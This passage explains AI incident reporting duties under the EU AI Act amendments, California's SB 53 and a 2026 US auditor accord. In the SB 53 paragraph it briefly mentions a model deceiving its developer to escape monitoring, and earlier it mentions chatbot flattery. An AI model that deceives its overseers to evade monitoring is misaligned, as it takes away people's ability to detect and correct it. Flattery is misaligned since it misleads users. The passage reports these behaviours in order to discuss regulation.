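The July amendments also changed who receives some reports. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains that the EU's AI Office now supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and receives their incident reports. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 30*, a company that uses a high-risk system must report an incident itself if it can't reach the provider within 24 hours. National authorities then have seven days to act.

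These duties would not cover most of the faults in AI services. The boot shop's chatbot is not high-risk, and a coding assistant's forgetfulness or a chatbot's flattery would not normally count as a serious incident unless it caused someone serious harm. The deadlines also start only when a company learns of an incident, so a company that takes four months to notice one can still report it on time. The monitoring duty in Article 72 may therefore matter more than the deadlines.

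Even for major incidents, it can be unclear whether the EU AI Act requires a report. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be. Regulators can also ask questions without waiting for a report. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

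California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is narrower. The critical safety incidents it covers include injuries or deaths caused by loss of control of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring in a way that makes catastrophe more likely. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Companies report to the state's Office of Emergency Services, which must publish anonymized summaries each year from 2027. Those summaries could include incidents that never reached the news, though probably very few.

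Reuters reports in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that, under the US accord of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are to hire outside auditors by 31 December to examine their safety work. The commitments are voluntary, and minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start before they know what to measure against. It would be useful for them to check early on which of the actions promised in past incident reviews each company completed.
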